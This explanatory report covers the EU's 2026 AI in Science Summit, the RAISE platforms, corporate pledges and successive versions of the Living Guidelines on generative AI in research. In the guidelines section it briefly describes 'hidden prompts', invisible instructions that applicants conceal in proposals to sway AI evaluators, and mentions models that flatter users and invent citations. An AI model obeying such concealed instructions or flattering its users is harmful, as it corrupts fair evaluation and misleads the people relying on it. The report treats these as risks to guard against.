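The second AI in Science Summit took place in Dublin on 15 and 16 October 2026. University College Dublin and the funding agency Research Ireland coordinated it, according to *AI in Science Summit 2026 (AIS26)* by the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU. There, the Commission presented updated Living Guidelines and launched three connected platforms: the RAISE Hub, the RAISE Forum and the RAISE Observatory.

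The Hub is meant to be a single place to find people, data, computing power and expertise, according to *RAISE Hub* (2026), an announcement from EGI, a European federation of computing centres. This would be useful because there are so many EU initiatives on AI in research that a scientist could easily miss the one that would help. A study presented to a working group in June counted around 70 since 2015, according to DZS (2026), a Czech agency for international education. Most had begun around 2024 or 2025, and many were still building up.

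One of its first services is a registry of good practice. Chiang Jurado (2026), in *Cross-disciplinary reuse of BioImage.IO AI models in Galaxy*, describes an entry that shows scientists from any discipline how to analyse images with AI models on Galaxy, an open data analysis platform that provides the computing power. A biologist with a thousand microscope images could learn from the entry what to do and which tutorial to follow. Chiang Jurado adds that RAISE is "at this stage" focused on learning what researchers need. The Forum has a similar purpose and lets the working groups discuss their subjects with other scientists.

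The platforms are available to use, but they mainly help scientists find resources that other organisations provide. They do not yet pool those resources as the Commission described in the Strategy.

### What companies pledged

The Commission also asked companies and foundations to contribute. The first seven to make pledges were the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the chipmaker Nvidia, the publishers Elsevier and Frontiers, the drug company Sanofi, the French AI developer Mistral, and Google DeepMind, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). They can offer access to AI models, computing, software licences, data, training or money. The Commission requires "sustained support" that goes beyond their direct commercial interests and will review the pledges every year.

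Only Google appears to have given figures. Reuters' *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud to allow European researchers access to frontier models* (2026) reports that it will offer up to 200 European researchers access to its frontier models and $3 million in computing credits. The credits form a shared pool, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud grant European researchers access to frontier AI models* (2026). Divided equally among 200 people, the pool would come to $15,000 each, and its total value is less than 3% of the pilot's budget. The tools include AlphaFold 3 for molecular biology, AlphaGenome for genetics and WeatherNext for forecasting.

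The Commission will choose the 200 researchers from those RAISE supports, according to the Austrian magazine trend's *Google stellt seine KI europäischen Forschern zur Verfügung* (2026). This prevents Google from picking the laboratories it would most like as customers. This restriction may also delay the offer, because few researchers will probably qualify until the networks have their grants.

The advisers had warned that a few companies controlled the tools of science. The pledges ease part of that problem by widening access. Experts had complained that only researchers in the United States could use Google's most advanced models, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Google diz que liberará a grupo de pesquisadores o acesso a modelos* (2026), and some Europeans will now be able to use them too. But scientists who get access on a company's terms still depend on that company. In the Strategy,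 the European Commission warned of "vendor lock-in", in which scientists who cannot get enough public computing turn to private providers and then find it hard to leave. Google Cloud's credits could have this effect, because a team that builds its analysis around Google's tools will have to pay or rebuild the work elsewhere once the credits run out.

The Commission's condition about commercial interests does not offer much protection. Free access to a product can be both generous and good marketing, and an outsider can hardly tell which motive came first. With 200 researchers, the effect on European science will be small either way. It would matter much more if pledges grew while the gigafactories remained unbuilt, because companies would then be meeting a need that the Commission had promised to meet with public machines.

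Mistral's agreement with CERN is a different kind of partnership, in which a public laboratory contributes data and expertise that the company lacks. According to CERN, the two signed a statement of intent to develop a "Large Physics Model". Physicists at CERN's Large Hadron Collider now use a chain of specialised programs to identify the particles produced by a collision from detector signals. The new model would learn the whole chain from billions of simulated collisions. It could also flag unexpected signals and help assess designs for future detectors. CERN has a strong reason to try this, because an upgrade due to start operating around 2030 will produce ten times as many collisions.

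CERN's chief information officer, Enrica Porcari, said the partners wanted to develop capabilities that the whole physics community could share. However, their announcement gives no budget, delivery date or licence, so it is unclear whether other scientists will be able to inspect the model or run it themselves. RAISE's role in the partnership is also unclear. The Commission presented the partnership in Dublin as part of its pledging initiative, but CERN did not mention RAISE in its own announcement.

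## What do the Living Guidelines ask of researchers, and how have they changed?

The Living Guidelines are a short document of advice on generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content on request. They are for researchers in every field, with or without an EU grant, so many scientists will come across them before they come across RAISE. The European Research Area Forum develops the text, and the Commission's research department publishes it. In the Forum, national governments, the Commission and bodies that represent universities and other research organisations discuss policy.

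Science|Business' *AI has a place in research, but not in evaluation* (2024) reports that the Commission published the first version of the guidelines on 20 March 2024. SwissCore's *New guidelines on the use of AI in research* adds that Vestager announced it at a Commission research event. The advisers' Opinion is dated a week later, so the guidelines ran alongside the advice and did not result from it. The first version, the European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2024), already lists the advisers' work as a complementary activity.

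In the Strategy, the Commission promised to update the guidelines regularly. This was a fairly easy promise, because the Forum had planned from the start to revise them and had already done so once.

### Legal status and revision

The guidelines are not binding, and laws, university policies and funders' rules take precedence over them. Some of the advice repeats obligations researchers already have, such as those under EU data protection law. A university or funder can make the rest compulsory by adding it to its own rules.

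Anyone can suggest changes through an online form, which stays open between revisions. The Commission also runs working groups, one of which includes STM, the trade association of scientific publishers. STM's *EU COM group on generative AI use in science* reports that new groups formed after the third version to consider AI in the evaluation of proposals, AI in peer review, and how researchers should declare their use of AI. Publishers have a direct interest in the work on peer review because they organise most of it.

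| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| First | March 2024 | Separate recommendations for researchers, research organisations and funders |
| Second | April 2025 | Warnings about invented citations and models that flatter the user; environmental impact; disclosure without penalty; no role for AI in judging the science in proposals |
| Third | May 2026 | AI used by third parties, for example in meetings; hidden prompts; a longer list of what reviewers should not do |
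| Fourth | October 2026 | AI agents; more detail on peer review and the evaluation of proposals; new structure and principles |

The third version appeared on 8 May 2026 and was "limited and technical", according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission publishes update of ERA Living Guidelines on responsible use* (2026). The fourth followed five months later, in time for the Dublin summit. The European Commission's notice of 16 October, *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative AI in research* (2026), describes it as the most comprehensive update so far.

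### The four principles

The first three versions start from reliability, honesty, respect and accountability, four values in the European code of conduct for research integrity. In the fourth version, the European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), the recommendations follow from four more practical principles:

- Researchers should always consider whether AI is "the right and best tool" for a task.
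- Researchers and their institutions remain accountable.
- Confidentiality is "non-negotiable".
- Transparency and disclosure are necessary for trust.

In the second and third versions of the guidelines, researchers were to check whether a tool suited the task as a way of limiting AI's environmental impact. The check is now a general test, and a researcher who applies it may decide not to use AI at all.

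The tone towards AI is nevertheless more positive. Until May 2026, the introduction contained a warning that these tools could harm research integrity "in many respects". In October, "many" became "some" and "harm" became "challenge". The Forum now describes AI as a possible "fundamental partner or tool" in research and mentions mathematical problems that AI recently solved or helped to solve. It also stresses that the recommendations are "not new requirements" but existing principles applied to new tools.

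### What each group should do

Most of the detailed advice took shape in the first three versions, before the Forum restructured and expanded it in October. The third version, the European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) of May, has six recommendations for researchers:

- Take responsibility for everything produced with AI, check its references and summaries, and never list it as an author.
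- Disclose substantial use, normally in the methods section, and discuss the tool's limits, including its tendency to give different answers to the same question.
- Keep unpublished work out of external AI systems unless there are assurances that nobody will reuse it, and share other people's personal data only with their consent or on another legal basis.
- Respect the law and other people's authorship, because AI output may draw on someone's results without credit.
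- Keep learning how to use the tools well, and limit their environmental impact.
- Refrain from substantial use in work that affects other researchers, such as peer review.

In the May version, using AI to interpret data, review literature, find research gaps or develop hypotheses can count as "substantial" use, but using it for basic editorial help does not.

The guidelines ask research organisations to train staff at every career level, keep track of how they use AI, build the guidelines into their own rules and, where possible, run AI tools that they control. The last request is probably the most expensive and the most useful, because it gives scientists somewhere safe to put confidential data. Organisations should also make sure that researchers do not suffer for being open about using AI. The Forum cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, which found that writing may get a lower score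 when the writer discloses help from AI.

Funders should support training, be open about their own use of AI, and ask applicants to declare substantial use. Since May, they should also guard against hidden prompts, instructions that an applicant conceals in a document (for example, as invisible text) to make an AI system judge it more favourably.

The May version also covers AI tools used by outside partners. A partner's note-taking tool can record a confidential meeting and send the contents to a company unfamiliar to the other participants. Researchers should tell partners about this risk and about their own use of such tools.

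### The wording on peer review and proposals

In each of the first three versions, reviewers were to "refrain from using generative AI tools substantially" when they reviewed papers or proposals, but the examples in the footnotes changed. In 2024, reviewers could use AI to search for background information but not for "delegating the evaluation or the assessment of a paper". The May 2026 footnote lists three more uses to avoid: drafting a review report, evaluating a funding proposal, and "helping to understand the main elements of a paper". Reviewers can still ask AI about an individual concept.

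The guidelines changed more for funders. In 2024 funders could use AI in managing evaluations if they were open about it and protected fairness and confidentiality. A year later, the European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2025) stated that AI could improve a funder's internal processes but "cannot take a role" in assessing a project's scientific content. The May 2026 text has the same sentence. In October the Commission "clarified and expanded" the guidance on proposals, which it said was in response to scientists' needs.

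### A proposal and its reviewer

Suppose an ecologist has ten years of unpublished pollution measurements from a river and interviews with the farmers who live beside it. She wants an AI agent (a system that can plan and carry out multi-step tasks) to analyse the material and draft a grant proposal.

She should first decide whether an agent suits the work. It may suit the measurements but not the interviews, which contain personal data. She needs the farmers' consent or another legal basis before she gives the interviews to an external system. If she gives it the measurements, she needs assurance that nobody will reuse them. A system run by her own university would avoid much of this difficulty. Agents can call on other tools while they work, so she has to know where the data may go as well as which company runs the model.

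The analysis is a substantial use of AI, so she should disclose it. She is also responsible for the result. If the agent wrote code, she could sensibly check the result by keeping the code and running it again. But an agent may take hundreds of steps, and although she is accountable for all of them, she has to decide which ones to inspect based on how serious a mistake would be.

If the agent found the research gap and suggested the hypotheses in her proposal, a funder that follows the guidelines will expect her to declare it. If it only corrected her English, she has nothing to declare. If she supplied two pages of notes and it wrote the other eight, this could be editorial help or something more under the May wording, so declaring it is safer. She should also check that every paper cited exists and contains what the agent attributed to it.

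The proposal then goes to a chemist, who is short of time and wants a chatbot to summarise and assess it. Pasting it into a public chatbot would expose the ecologist's unpublished ideas. He could avoid that by running a model on his own computer, but the May version would still rule out using it to assess the proposal, because the model could be wrong or biased and the ecologist would suffer the consequences. He may use AI to look up a method he does not know.

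The rules also depend on which funder he is reviewing for. *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), from the European Research Council (ERC), sets stricter and more exact rules. ERC reviewers may not use AI, even a local model, to summarise a proposal so that they can avoid reading it. They may use AI to polish or translate their reports if they do not disclose personal data or any of the proposal. They may also use a secure tool to turn their own bullet points into paragraphs, although the ERC would prefer the bullet points. Germany's main research funder, the DFG, is more permissive and lets reviewers enter proposal content into an AI system if they take care that nobody stores it or uses it for another purpose. With that precaution, the chemist could enter a DFG proposal into an external AI tool, which the ERC's rules would forbid for one of its own proposals. Under the Living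 Guidelines, he should follow the funder's rules in each case.

The guidelines let applicants use AI for almost everything if they are open about it, but reviewers can use it for very little. This difference is defensible because applicants mostly suffer the consequences of their own mistakes and reviewers don't. It could become hard to sustain, though, if AI lets scientists write many more proposals and the same number of reviewers have to read them without its help.

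### Uptake and compliance

Research institutions have noticed the guidelines. The Swedish Research Council's *New guidelines for using AI in Europe* (2024) passed on the main points within three weeks of the first version. SETU, an Irish university, has framed its own principles around them in *Core principles*. Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *The European Commission has updated its Living Guidelines* told staff about the changes, including the greater emphasis on checking sources and summaries.

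However, copies of the guidelines can go out of date unless institutions keep checking for new versions. *Key AI Ethics*, from the German environmental research centre UFZ, reproduces the recommendations to researchers, including a separate point against fabricated material. The Forum moved that point into a footnote in 2025, so UFZ's list seems to come from the first version.

Evidence that the guidelines have changed anyone's behaviour is much harder to find. There appears to be no study that compares researchers before and after the guidelines, or institutions with and without them. Briefly's *More than half of researchers now use AI for peer review* describes a survey of about 1,600 academics in 111 countries, more than half of whom had used AI while reviewing manuscripts, often against guidance. The survey suggests that advice alone has not kept AI out of peer review, but it does not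 measure compliance with the Commission's guidelines because it covers guidance of every kind and extends far beyond Europe.

Researchers seem to want guidance. In a survey by the publisher Wiley, 84% of respondents used AI and 73% wanted publishers to advise them on it, according to UKSG's *New Wiley guidelines for researchers on responsible AI use* (2025). Wiley published the figures with its own guidelines, so it had a reason to stress the demand.

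### Should the guidance be voluntary?

The best argument for voluntary guidelines is that they can be updated quickly. The Forum was able to add guidance on AI agents five months after its previous revision, whereas changing an EU law usually takes years. Binding rules would also be difficult to enforce. When the first version of the guidelines came out, the ERC's president, Maria Leptin, said that a ban on using AI to write proposals would be "unpoliceable". Much reviewing would be just as hard to police, because a funder can hardly see what a reviewer does on a laptop at home.

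But voluntary guidance relies on researchers to be honest about their AI use, and those who disclose it may be at a disadvantage if readers judge their work more harshly as a result. Funders are also free to set different rules. The Humboldt Foundation (2025), which supports research fellowships in Germany, does not require applicants to declare AI use and considers attempts to detect AI-written text neither useful nor feasible. It was partly reassured by its own tests, in which AI could not write a convincing proposal independently. Those tests date from 2025 or earlier, and AI has become much more capable since.

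Common standards for disclosure would help with some of this by making it clearer what to declare, though researchers might still be tempted to declare nothing. The World Conference on Research Integrity (2026) has been consulting on a global standard for research articles, with the second of three rounds running from July to October 2026.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, raises a more basic objection. Its *AIAL Statement on Generative AI and Scientific Integrity* (2026) argues that "responsible" use of generative AI is difficult, if not impossible, to put into practice because of the technology's environmental harm, exploited labour, data extraction, concentrated power and links to surveillance. The Lab considers refusing to use it a valid choice. The Forum's first principle leaves room for that choice, but disclosing every prompt and protecting every file does not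 address how companies built the model.

The Commission also has difficulty with oversight. On 30 October 2026, two weeks after the fourth version appeared, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked it to improve how it records the use of AI by the outside experts who evaluate projects for EU funding (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation*, 2026). Better records would at least show how often those experts report using AI, which is not known for most reviewers now.
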